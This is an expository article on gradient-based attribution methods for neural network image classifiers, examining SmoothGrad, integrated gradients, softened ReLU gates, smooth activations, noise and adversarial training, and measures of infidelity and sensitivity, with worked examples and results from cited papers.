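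The network can still react to the presence of noise, because every copy contains the same amount. If certain units respond to noise, they may be on in all 50 copies but off in the clean photograph. The average gradient then describes how the network treats noisy photographs. If the network was trained on clean photographs, experiments are needed to tell whether it treats the original similarly.

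### A best-fitting linear model

SmoothGrad can also be interpreted as fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on noisy copies of an input, without using gradients. LIME, a widely used explanation method, alters an input at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal and colleagues study a variant called C-LIME, which uses Gaussian noise and fits an ordinary linear model by least squares. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same scores in expectation when both methods use the same noise.

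The proof is short when the noise is independent across pixels. C-LIME looks for a constant c and a list of coefficients b that minimise

E[(f(x + ε) − c − b·ε)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives E[f(x + ε) ε] = σ²b, because the noise averages to zero and has variance σ² in each pixel. Dividing by σ² gives b = E[f(x + ε) ε]/σ², which is the second formula for ∇F. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it requires the function to be continuous. For the decision tree, which is not continuous, C-LIME would find the tree's slope, while SmoothGrad would average gradients that are all zero.

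This is a stronger justification for SmoothGrad than the cleaner look of its maps. The map gives the coefficients of the linear model that best predicts the network's output on noisy copies of the input, but it does not show how well that model fits, and the fit can be poor. In the zigzag at σ = 0.002, the linear model explains over 99% of the variance in the output. At σ = 0.01 it explains only 75%, and the rest comes from the teeth. At σ = 0.1 the share is above 99% again, because the trend in x₁ now changes the output far more than the teeth do. Reporting this share alongside the map would show how much of the network's local behaviour the smoothing has left out. Researchers could estimate it by testing the linear model on fresh noisy copies.

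*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises the idea by defining an explanation as the simple model that best approximates the network over a chosen neighbourhood, according to a chosen measure of error. Unlike LIME, the framework requires the simple model to have the same inputs and type of output as the network. Two measures of error lead to SmoothGrad: the squared error in the slope, E[‖∇f(x + ε) − b‖²], which the mean gradient minimises, and the squared error in the output, which C-LIME minimises.

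The mean gradient and the slope of the best-fit line agree only because the noise is Gaussian. If the noise in x₂ were instead uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, it would cover exactly one full tooth of the zigzag from any starting point, and the mean x₂ gradient would be zero everywhere. But the line that best fits the outputs around 0.505 would have a slope of 0.75. Someone who changes the noise distribution therefore has to decide whether to match slopes or outputs.

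SmoothGrad also needs fewer samples than C-LIME. For a linear network, one gradient is exact, whereas C-LIME needs at least 268,204 noisy copies of an Inception input to determine all the coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on SmoothGrad's sample count that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while their bound for C-LIME contains the number of features itself. In their experiments, which included shopping and financial data, both methods converged with far fewer samples than the bounds require, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

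### Other kernels and noise in the weights

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bell curve with a general kernel, a function that sets how much weight each nearby input gets. It also allows the samples to come from a different distribution, as long as they are reweighted to compensate. The paper proves that the estimate is correct on average and converges to the gradient of the smoothed network. The kernel determines this limit, and the sampling distribution affects only how quickly the estimate converges. SmoothGrad is the case in which the kernel and the sampling distribution are both Gaussian.

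Zhou and colleagues' definition requires a kernel to be zero outside some bounded region. They write that the Gaussian meets all their conditions, but it fails this one, as do three of the four alternatives they test. This is harmless for the Gaussian because a ReLU network's gradient is bounded. It matters more for the kernel they call Poisson, which statisticians call the Cauchy distribution. Its extreme values are so common that if a network's output keeps growing in some direction, the average output may not exist, although the average gradient does.

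The kernel's shape made little difference to SmoothGrad. On a test of whether maps fall on the labelled object, all five kernels scored between 0.67 and 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the raw gradient. All five also made the maps less concentrated on a few pixels. This suggests the width of the neighbourhood matters more than the exact weights within it.

Zhou and colleagues also propose setting the width σ so that 90% or 95% of the noise values are smaller in magnitude than the gap between the highest and the average pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, this gives a σ of about 0.30 or 0.26, well above the 10–20% that Smilkov and colleagues preferred. The rule limits how often pixels leave their valid range, but it doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

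Noisy copies outside that range can distort the map. In the zigzag at σ = 0.15, about 2.3% of noisy copies of the input (0.3, 0.505) have a negative x₁. The unit max(0, x₁) is off there, so the smoothed x₁ gradient is 0.977, although the true slope is 1 for every valid input. The effect is much larger for a black pixel in a photograph, because half of its noisy values are below zero. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) links such out-of-range samples to extra noise in SmoothGrad maps and adapts the sampling in response.

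The general formula also covers noise in the weights. NoiseGrad keeps the image fixed and multiplies each weight by a random factor close to 1, while FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest 50 samples of the weights and 50 of the image, so FusionGrad needs 2,500 gradients per map. Like averaging over training runs, averaging over weights can remove features specific to the network a user wants to explain.

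### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients averages along the line from a baseline image z to the actual image x, and then multiplies by the difference between the two images. In a ReLU network the line crosses a finite number of activation regions, so the score of feature i is an exact sum:

(xᵢ − zᵢ) × (ℓ₁g₁ + ℓ₂g₂ + … ),

where ℓ₁ is the fraction of the line inside the first region, g₁ is the derivative with respect to feature i there, and so on. The line from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.505) in the zigzag crosses 51 regions. Slightly more of it lies on rising slopes than on falling ones, so the average x₂ gradient is 0.0198, and multiplying by 0.505 gives 0.01, the same score as before.

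Software usually approximates the sum with evenly spaced points, which can cause large errors. With 25 points, all of them land on rising slopes of the zigzag, and the score for x₂ is 1.01 instead of 0.01. With 50 points, they alternate between rising and falling slopes, and the score is 0. The error with 25 points is detectable because exact scores must add up to the difference in output between x and the baseline, which is 0.31, and these add up to 1.31.

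Averaging gradients along a path also handles saturation, which averaging over noise does not. For the saturated function from the first section, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) at x = 0.8, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives a slope of about 0.001. The slope is 1 along 62.5% of the path from 0 to 0.8, so integrated gradients gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the full effect of the feature. But the path samples only one line, and gradients along it can still fluctuate in ways that averaging over other directions would smooth out.

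Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues try to combine SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. They average the linear approximation f(x) ≈ f(z) + (x − z)·∇f(z) over many points z near x, which removes the need for a single baseline. The score of feature i is the average of (xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f(z)/∂zᵢ over these points. In their experiments, each z is x plus Gaussian noise.

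The table compares noise scales (σ) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 100 noisy copies per map. Patches of 15 × 15 pixels were replaced with random values, starting with the highest attribution, and the table gives the area under the curve of the falling class score. A smaller area means that the score fell faster, so the map was better at identifying important patches. The values of σ apply to normalised inputs, so they are not fractions of the pixel range.

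| σ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.001 | 23.60 | 23.14 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

Goh and colleagues attribute the poor results at small σ to activation regions. Copies that stay in the same region as x have the same gradient as x, so if most of them stay there, averaging changes little. The noise therefore has to be large enough to move copies out of the region, but small enough for the linear approximation to remain useful.

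The first condition is necessary, but probably not sufficient. These images have 150,528 numbers, so even noise with σ = 0.01 moves them by a distance of about 4. That very likely takes them out of their original activation region, yet the results are no better than at σ = 0.0001. Averaging helps only if the noisy copies move far enough for their gradients to differ substantially, which can require crossing many boundaries if the gradient changes little at each one.

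With Gaussian noise, SmoothTaylor also differs from SmoothGrad in measuring curvature instead of slope. Its average score for feature i equals −σ² times the second derivative of the smoothed network with respect to that feature. A linear model has no curvature, so each of its features would score zero with unlimited samples. With finite samples, each score is a random error whose typical size is proportional to the feature's coefficient. Goh and colleagues use absolute values both to draw the maps and to rank the patches, so these errors could still highlight the features with large gradients. Some of SmoothTaylor's measured performance may therefore come from sampling error rather than curvature.

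They also searched for the best σ for each image, which lowered the area for DenseNet121 to 19.55. This gain is hard to interpret because the search minimised the same score that they reported. When they searched for the least noisy map instead, the area rose to 22.14, worse than with a fixed σ of 0.5, so the least noisy maps were not the best at identifying important patches.

### Averaging the gates

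SmoothGrad recomputes the gradient for every noisy copy of the input, although in a ReLU network only the gates differ between copies. With one hidden layer, the gates can be averaged exactly without sampling. A unit's pre-activation z is a linear function of the input, so under noise it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖∇z‖, and the unit is on with probability Φ(z / (σ‖∇z‖)). Replacing each gate of 0 or 1 with this probability gives the exact gradient of the smoothed network, and in the zigzag it reproduces the table of smoothed gradients.

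This shortcut generally doesn't work for deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the average of the gradient W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ is generally different from W₃E[D₂]W₂E[D₁]W₁, the product with averaged gates. For example, max(0, max(0, x)) is the same function as max(0, x), so SmoothGrad gives 0.5 at x = 0. But each of its two gates is on half the time, so multiplying their averages gives 0.25. This is too low because the gates always switch together, which the separate averages don't capture. With ten such layers, multiplying the averages would give about 0.001 instead of 0.5.

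*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which approximates the expected gradient to gain speed. It splits the expected gradient into parts across the network's layers, so that only the nonlinearities need averaging. In its simplest form, this kind of split amounts to using the product of averaged gates. The paper reports more than a hundredfold speed-up over SmoothGrad and strong benchmark results. Any such method needs roughly one backward pass, so the comparison is presumably with SmoothGrad using well over a hundred samples, rather than the customary 50.

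SmoothGrad may need thousands of samples to produce an accurate map, more than most users can run, and SmoothDiff addresses this weakness. But wherever a decomposition ignores dependence between layers, it replaces SmoothGrad's random error, which shrinks with more samples, with a systematic error that more samples don't reduce. A map can score well on a benchmark without being close to ∇F, so a good score doesn't show that this error is small. Comparing SmoothDiff with SmoothGrad at a very large number of samples would be a more direct test.

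Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, also soften the gates, but only when computing the explanation. The network classifies the image as usual. On the way back, each ReLU multiplies the gradient by Φ(z/τ) instead of 0 or 1, where τ sets the softness. With τ = 0.6, a unit with a pre-activation of −0.3 passes on 31% of the gradient instead of none, and one at +0.3 passes on 69% instead of all of it. Max pooling similarly shares the gradient among the competing values. (Replacing ReLUs with softplus after training softens the gates in much the same way, but also changes the network's output.)

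Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the soft gate as the expected gate in a neighbourhood of the image, assuming that pre-activations vary normally and independently. Their method fits this justification only loosely, because they use the same τ for every ReLU, while noise of a fixed size moves some pre-activations much more than others. Their setting therefore does not correspond to any single σ. In a network with several layers, the result may not be the gradient of any function, so it lacks the clear meaning that SmoothGrad has as the gradient of a smoothed network.

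Satkiewicz and colleagues' softened gradient nevertheless performed well on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used it, or its equivalent for transformers, in place of the ordinary gradient in four explanation methods and three networks. Results clearly improved in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened in seven and were inconclusive in seven. For a ResNet50, infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts changes in the output, was 83.3 with the ordinary gradient, 66.9 with SmoothGrad and 6.0 with the softened gradient. Infidelity depends on the overall size of the scores as well as their pattern, so softening could account for part of the gap by shrinking the scores.

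Adding input noise on top of the soft gates made the ResNet50 maps worse, raising infidelity from 6.0 to 8.1. It also nearly doubled the maps' sensitivity to small changes in the image, from 0.12 to 0.22, probably because random sampling adds error. The large gap between soft gates and SmoothGrad could mean that soft gates compute SmoothGrad's expected map more efficiently and SmoothGrad's usual number of samples is far too small, or that soft gates compute something substantially different. Running SmoothGrad with several thousand samples on the same photographs would distinguish between the two.

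## Experiments that train networks to have smoother gradients

SmoothGrad and softened gates describe a smoother function than the network that classified the image. Another approach is to train a smooth network and use its raw gradient, which is the exact derivative of the function that makes the predictions. If two networks differ only in their activation function and the smoother one has cleaner gradient maps, the sharp corners of ReLUs probably helped cause the noise.

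Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues ran this experiment in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that the scattered pixels in a saliency map show that the network relies on very fine detail, in which case one should change the network and not the map. Smilkov and colleagues had conjectured that the pixels come from meaningless local variations in the gradient.

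### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The smooth replacement is softplus, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. With β = 0.9, the slope is 0.1 at z = −2.4 and 0.9 at z = 2.4. With β = 50, the slope rises by the same amount between z = −0.04 and z = 0.04, so the function is almost a ReLU.

Copying a trained ReLU network's weights into a softplus network would only produce another surrogate. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes an earlier finding that, with one hidden layer and a suitable β, the raw gradient of such a copy approximates SmoothGrad on the original. This works because the slope of softplus nearly matches a ReLU's average gate under noise when β is about 1.7 divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the pre-activation. Softplus with β = 0.9 therefore corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9 in every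 pre-activation.

Mehrpanah and colleagues instead trained each softplus network from scratch, so its weights could adapt to the activation function and even undo the smoothing. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights has the same effect as doubling β. The value of β therefore doesn't determine how smooth the trained network is, so one has to measure its gradients.

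### Expected frequency

To measure how speckled a map is, Mehrpanah and colleagues use a quantity they call expected frequency. They compute it as follows:

1. Replace each pixel's score with its rank among all the scores in the map.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split the map into patterns from coarse to fine, and find the power (squared strength) of each.
3. Average the power over all directions in the image, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.
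4. Multiply each spatial frequency by its share of the power, and add up the products.

A lower expected frequency means a smoother map. If 80% of a map's power is at 10 cycles per image width and 20% is at 100, its expected frequency is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If the power is split equally between the two, the expected frequency is 55.

Ranking the pixels prevents a few extreme scores from dominating the result. But it also spreads out scores that were almost equal, so faint fluctuations in a nearly blank background can count as much as strong ones on the object. As a result, speckle that a viewer might hardly see can raise a map's expected frequency.

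### From a sharp function to a speckled map

Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a theorem to connect speckle within one gradient map to erratic changes in the gradient between images, which do not explain the speckle by themselves. According to the theorem, sharper transitions in the network's output lead to more high-frequency detail across the pixels of its gradient when neighbouring pixels in the input tend to be similar, as they do in photographs.

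The argument approximates the trained network by a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training image. Earlier theory suggests that the bumps of a ReLU network have a pointed peak, like exp(−|d|), where d is the distance from the training image. A smoother activation function rounds off the peak. The proof then keeps only one training image and compares it pixel by pixel with the image to be explained.

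Suppose the image to be explained differs from the training image by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 along a row of four pixels. The slopes of the pointed bump at these differences are 0.74, 0.90, −0.90 and −0.74. For a rounded bump, exp(−d²), they are 0.55, 0.20, −0.20 and −0.55. The pointed bump's slope flips abruptly where the difference changes sign, which adds high spatial frequencies to the map when it happens between neighbouring pixels.

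This argument has a serious gap because it gives each pixel its own bump. In the usual kernel of this kind, d is the overall distance between the two images, so the derivative with respect to a pixel is that pixel's difference multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pixel. Both bumps would therefore give slopes in the proportion 3, 1, −1, −3, and the pointed peak would add no speckle. A sum over many training images might behave differently, but the proof doesn't cover this case. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution about the approximation, and the support for the link comes mainly from their experiments.

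### The training runs

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with three to five layers, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette. For each dataset and size, they varied β, kept the architecture and training settings fixed, and repeated the training from ten random starts. On average, expected frequency rose with β in all four cases. Individual runs varied considerably, which they attribute to the starting weights.

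The following table gives the results for Imagenette in the paper's scaled units. The "gap" is the absolute change in expected frequency relative to the raw gradient. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the ReLUs.

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus, β = 0.9: expected frequency | Softplus, β = 0.9: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
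| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| LRP | 0.394 | 0.005 | undefined | undefined |

Replacing ReLU with softplus lowered the raw gradient's expected frequency by 48%, whereas SmoothGrad lowered it by 27% in the ReLU network and by only 3% in the softplus network. These results are consistent with jumps at region boundaries causing much of the speckle. When each unit switches on gradually, the gradient changes little between noisy copies of the input, so averaging has little variation to remove.

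But the two networks probably differ in more than jumps. SmoothGrad brought the ReLU network down to 0.286, still well above the softplus network's 0.202. Some of the remaining difference could be sampling error, and a larger σ might reduce it. The rest would be fine detail that only the ReLU network learned and that stays the same between noisy copies.

The halving may also overstate the usual effect. The paper's plots of expected frequency against β for Imagenette appear to show a fall of at most about a third at either image size.

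Softplus with β = 0.9 removes the ReLU's corner, but it can also make a unit much closer to linear. If a unit's pre-activations mostly lie between −1 and 1, its slope mostly stays between 0.29 and 0.71, while a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. The cleaner attribution maps could therefore come from weaker nonlinearity in general. A softplus network with β = 50 has no corners either, yet it would behave almost exactly like a ReLU network, so the width of the transition seems to affect the maps more than differentiability does.

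### Accuracy

Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training the networks in the main comparison once validation accuracy reached 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 60% on Imagenette. They did this because ReLU networks train faster than softplus networks and would otherwise have been further along. As a result, the networks were not very accurate. The cleanest maps in the table come from a classifier with about 60% accuracy on Imagenette, whereas Woerl and colleagues' ResNet18 networks reached 87–89%.

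In another test on Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs, until accuracy stopped improving. The smoother networks had lower final validation accuracy. Networks with higher β still tended to have more fine detail in their gradients, but the pattern was less clear than with the cap.

The loss of accuracy fits Mehrpanah and colleagues' view that ReLU networks use fine detail, some of which helps to classify photographs. If so, part of the speckle in a ReLU network's map reflects its use of that helpful detail. However, the smoother networks may also have done worse because they were harder to train. Mehrpanah and colleagues say their softplus networks converged less well partly because standard starting weights are designed for ReLUs.

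They also varied the architecture. Going from four layers to seven barely changed the power spectrum of the gradient maps. Batch normalisation generally added a lot of fine detail, and skip connections added only a little. Balduzzi and colleagues had found that skip connections make gradients less noisy. The two findings are compatible because that study compared gradients at different images, while expected frequency measures variation across the pixels of a single map. Softplus gave a lower expected frequency than ReLU in all these architectures.

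### What the explanation gap measures

The gap in the table stands in for a more direct measure of faithfulness. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate's gradient, added up over the data:

gap = the total of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² over the images x,

where f̃ is the surrogate. Most explanation methods don't specify their surrogate, so the paper uses the change in expected frequency instead. For SmoothGrad this substitution is unnecessary. Its map already estimates the surrogate's gradient, so one can subtract the raw gradient from it directly, although sampling error would inflate the result.

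The substitution loses a lot of information. Flipping a map from left to right moves every score to the wrong place but leaves the expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would be zero. Random speckle with the same expected frequency as the raw gradient would also have a gap of zero. In the ReLU network, the gap is 0.005 for LRP and 0.104 for SmoothGrad, which shows that LRP's maps are about as speckled as the raw gradient, but not that they highlight the same pixels.

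A gap of zero can also mean that a method did nothing. Guided backpropagation had no gap in the softplus network, presumably because that network has no ReLUs for the method to modify.

Even the direct definition does not show whether smoothing removes an artefact, because it measures the gap from the raw gradient. The raw gradient therefore has a gap of zero, and any smoothing that changes the gradient counts as a loss. In the zigzag at (0.3, 0.505), smoothing with σ = 0.01 changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (1, 0.018), which contributes about 3.9 to the gap. If the teeth kept shrinking but their slopes stayed the same, the contribution would approach 4, even as the zigzag became indistinguishable from x₁.

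This happens because the gap compares slopes, which gives extra weight to rapid oscillations. A ripple with a hundredth of the height and a hundredth of the period of a broad wave has the same slopes, so removing either adds the same amount to the gap. That makes the gap a sensible measure for studying minute changes to the image, but it could grow even when the network has improved for studying a larger change, such as removing the gazelle's horns.

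Mehrpanah and colleagues make a good case for being wary of hidden surrogates. The largest gap they report is for Grad-CAM on a pretrained ResNet-50, where expected frequency falls from 0.263 to 0.133, a gap of 0.130. (One copy of the preprint has 1.133 instead of 0.133, but this is an error, since it doesn't match the gap and the published version has 0.133.) A viewer who sees only the smooth Grad-CAM map cannot tell how much detail the network's own gradient contains.

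### Smooth activations in larger networks

Many newer networks use smooth activation functions. GELU multiplies z by the standard normal cumulative probability Φ(z), and SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both are slightly negative for negative z and approach zero as z becomes more negative. GELU is close to a ReLU averaged over standard Gaussian noise in its input, but that average also includes the standard normal density at z, added to zΦ(z).

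If ReLU corners were the main cause of speckle, GELU networks should have much cleaner maps than ReLU networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with the vision transformer ViT-B16, both pretrained on ImageNet. They also trained two versions of the transformer with different activation functions on Imagenette.

| Network | Activation | Training data | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
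| ResNet-50 | ReLU | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| ViT-B16 | GELU | ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |
| ViT-B16 | ReLU | Imagenette | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| ViT-B16 | GELU | Imagenette | 0.248 | 0.248 |

In the transformer, replacing ReLU with GELU slightly raised the expected frequency, although the theory predicts a decrease. The ReLU transformer's expected frequency (0.239) is also much closer to the small softplus network's (0.202) than to the small ReLU network's (0.390). Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more here than the activation function.

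One reason may be that the activation function affects only part of a transformer. The attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image, use a softmax and contain no ReLUs in either version. SmoothGrad's lack of effect also doesn't show that the transformer's maps are clean. Bacha and George saw a grid of squares in a transformer's maps that remained after averaging, and detail that stable raises expected frequency whatever the activation function is.

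SmoothGrad lowered ResNet-50's expected frequency by only 6%, compared with 27% in the small ReLU network, which is also a reason not to generalise from the small networks. ResNet-50's stride pattern and batch normalisation may add fine detail that averaging over noisy copies does not remove.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) introduce a variant of integrated gradients and compare it with older methods on networks with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. One of their measures is relative input stability. They make 50 small random changes to each of 100 ImageNet photographs, divide the relative change in the attribution map by the relative change in the photograph, and take the largest ratio for each photograph. A value of 20 means changing the photograph by 1% can change the map by 20%.

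| Network | Activation | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU, with smooth attention blocks | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 134.2 | 16.8 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 40.3 |

The activation function doesn't predict how the networks rank in stability. With integrated gradients, the least stable maps come from a SiLU network, and the partly ReLU-based MobileNetV4 is more stable than two of the four smooth networks. With SmoothGrad, the ReLU-based ResNet101 is by far the least stable, but its maps have the lowest estimated noise across their pixels. This is another case where instability between images doesn't match speckle within a map. However, the noise estimate depends on the overall size of the scores, which differs between networks.

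The comparison can't isolate the effect of the activation function because the networks also differ in architecture and training. Myana and colleagues did not test the raw gradient, and both methods in the table average over many inputs, which would hide some of the difference between ReLU and smooth networks. The comparison does show that a smooth activation function doesn't guarantee stable maps.

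Kinks can also come from other parts of a network, such as max pooling. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that explanations became more robust and had better infidelity scores when softplus replaced ReLU and a smooth version of the maximum replaced max pooling. This supports smoothing the network itself, but the result doesn't show how much each replacement contributed because both were made together.

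### Training on noisy images

Training can also make gradients more orderly without changing the units. Smilkov and colleagues compared gradient maps by eye and found that adding noise to the training images made the raw maps cleaner, and that the maps looked best when they also applied SmoothGrad.

Noise in training affects what the network learns. For a network trained to minimise squared error, the average loss over noisy copies of an image x with target y is

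(F(x) − y)² + the variance of f(x + ε) across the noisy copies,

where F is the smoothed network. Training therefore pushes the smoothed network towards the right answer and also penalises outputs that vary between noisy copies. If the network is linear around x, the variance is σ² times the squared length of the gradient, so the penalty favours small gradients.

But the penalty may do little about small, steep ripples. In the zigzag with σ = 0.1, the trend in x₁ contributes 0.01 to the variance and the teeth only 0.00003. Removing the teeth would therefore barely reduce the penalty, although they dominate the raw gradient. This may be why Mehrpanah and colleagues saw a negligible effect when they added Gaussian noise to their training images. They left out the detailed results, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement with Smilkov and colleagues comes from the amount of noise, the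 networks or how the maps were judged.

Noise training has a separate advantage for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. A network trained with the amount of noise that SmoothGrad adds has learned to classify these copies, so the average gradient is less likely to reflect a reaction to unfamiliar input.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging change within a fixed distance r of the image. If the score is linear around the image, that change alters the score by r times the length of the gradient, so this method also favours small gradients. It penalises ripples more than training with noise does. Starting from the bottom of a tooth in the zigzag, if each input can change by up to 0.1, the teeth contribute about a sixth of the largest possible change in output. Under noise of the same size, they contribute 0.3%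 of the variance in output.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, measured what this does to gradients in ReLU networks by comparing the raw gradient at an image with the gradient at the nearest point where the predicted class changes. That point lies on the decision boundary, which is different from the boundary between activation regions. If the image and that point are in the same activation region, the two gradients are identical. Otherwise they can be quite different, and the raw gradient may be perpendicular to a decision boundary that the network would have only if the image's region extended far enough.

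Finding the exact nearest point on the decision boundary takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues used the closest adversarial example found by several attacks. For CIFAR-10, the average difference between the gradients at the image and at this point was 59.9 in an ordinary network and 1.23 in an adversarially trained one. For ImageNet, it fell from 8.48 to between 0.41 and 2.25, depending on the kind of change the network was trained against. If they did not first scale the gradients to the same length, part of this fall reflects the smaller gradients of adversarially trained networks. But adversarial training also usually moves the decision boundary further from the image, which would give the gradient more distance over which to change.

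These networks still use ReLUs, so their gradients can still jump at region boundaries. If their gradients stay similar all the way to the decision boundary, the jumps must be small or mostly cancel. A ReLU network can therefore have an orderly gradient, and smooth activations do not guarantee one.

Orderly gradients were only loosely related to maps that pick out the object. When Wang and colleagues compared the agreement between the two gradients with four measures of how well raw-gradient maps located the object, the correlations were 0.40, 0.46, −0.19 and 0.07.

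*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks were clearly more robust with smooth activation functions such as softplus, SiLU and GELU than with ReLU, at almost the same accuracy. With a version of softplus, accuracy under attack rose from 33% to 38.7%. The paper attributes the improvement to better gradients during training, which make the attacks stronger and the weight updates more useful. It doesn't evaluate attribution maps, but it shows that replacing ReLU need not reduce accuracy as much as it did in the Imagenette experiment.

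The cleaner maps from an adversarially trained network can't explain decisions that an ordinary network has made. Wang and colleagues describe one account of adversarial training, in which it stops networks from using features that help predict the class but that an imperceptible change to the image can reverse. An ordinary network does use these features, and its speckled map may show them. Someone choosing which network to deploy may still prefer the adversarially trained one, partly for its maps.

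## Tests of faithfulness for smoothed attributions

Anyone explaining a network already in use must choose between its raw gradient and a smoothed version. There is no correct map to compare them with, so researchers test whether each map behaves as a faithful one should, for example by predicting how the output changes when the image changes. SmoothGrad does well on some of these tests and badly on others.

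### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a map as a list of coefficients for predicting changes in the output. They draw a random change δ to the image, multiply each pixel's score by the change in that pixel, and add up the products to get a prediction. They then square the difference between this prediction and the actual change in output, and average over many random changes:

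infidelity = E[(A·δ − (f(x + δ) − f(x)))²],

where A is the map. Lower values are better.

The choice of random changes can decide which map does better. In the zigzag at (0.3, 0.505), the raw gradient is (1, 2), and smoothing with σ = 0.01 turns it into (1, 0.018). If only x₂ moves, up or down by a fixed step, the errors in the predicted output are as follows:

| Step in x₂ | Error of the raw gradient | Error of the smoothed gradient |
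|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of δ. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best map is the raw gradient. If δ always replaces the image with the same baseline, any map that exactly predicts the resulting change in output is best. One such map is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image, which integrated gradients uses.

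When the input perturbations are Gaussian, minimising infidelity gives the same coefficients as C-LIME's least-squares fit, so the map with the lowest infidelity is the one SmoothGrad estimates. If a test draws its perturbations from the same noise distribution as SmoothGrad, another map can achieve lower infidelity than SmoothGrad only because of sampling error.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues define it as the largest difference between the map at x and the map at any image within distance r of x. In the zigzag with r = 0.1, the sensitivity is 4 for the raw gradient and about 0.04 after smoothing with σ = 0.01.

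Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, explain that low sensitivity is desirable because users often assume that an explanation of one input also applies to inputs that look similar. But low sensitivity isn't enough, since a map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero and explains nothing, as Yeh and colleagues point out. They add that if the network's output changes sharply with small changes to the input, a faithful map may have to be sensitive too.

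### Why moderate smoothing can improve both

Increasing x₂ by 0.1 in the zigzag leaves the output unchanged, whether x₂ starts at 0.505 or 0.515. The raw gradients at these two inputs predict changes of 0.2 and −0.2. If a network responds the same way at two nearby inputs and the maps there predict different responses, at least one must be wrong. Yeh and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that if the map is much more sensitive than the network's output, infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

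Averaging the maps lets their errors cancel. In this example, the average of 0.2 and −0.2 is the correct answer. A second theorem gives a condition under which smoothing lowers infidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps nearby.

C₂ measures how well the errors cancel, from 0 if they cancel completely to 1 if they don't cancel at all. C₁ measures how much the network's response to the change δ varies across the neighbourhood, relative to the size of the errors. With C₂ = 0.5 and C₁ = 0.01, the factor is 0.625, so the smoothed attribution's infidelity is at least 37.5% below the neighbourhood average. With the same C₂ and C₁ = 0.09, the factor is 1.25, and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

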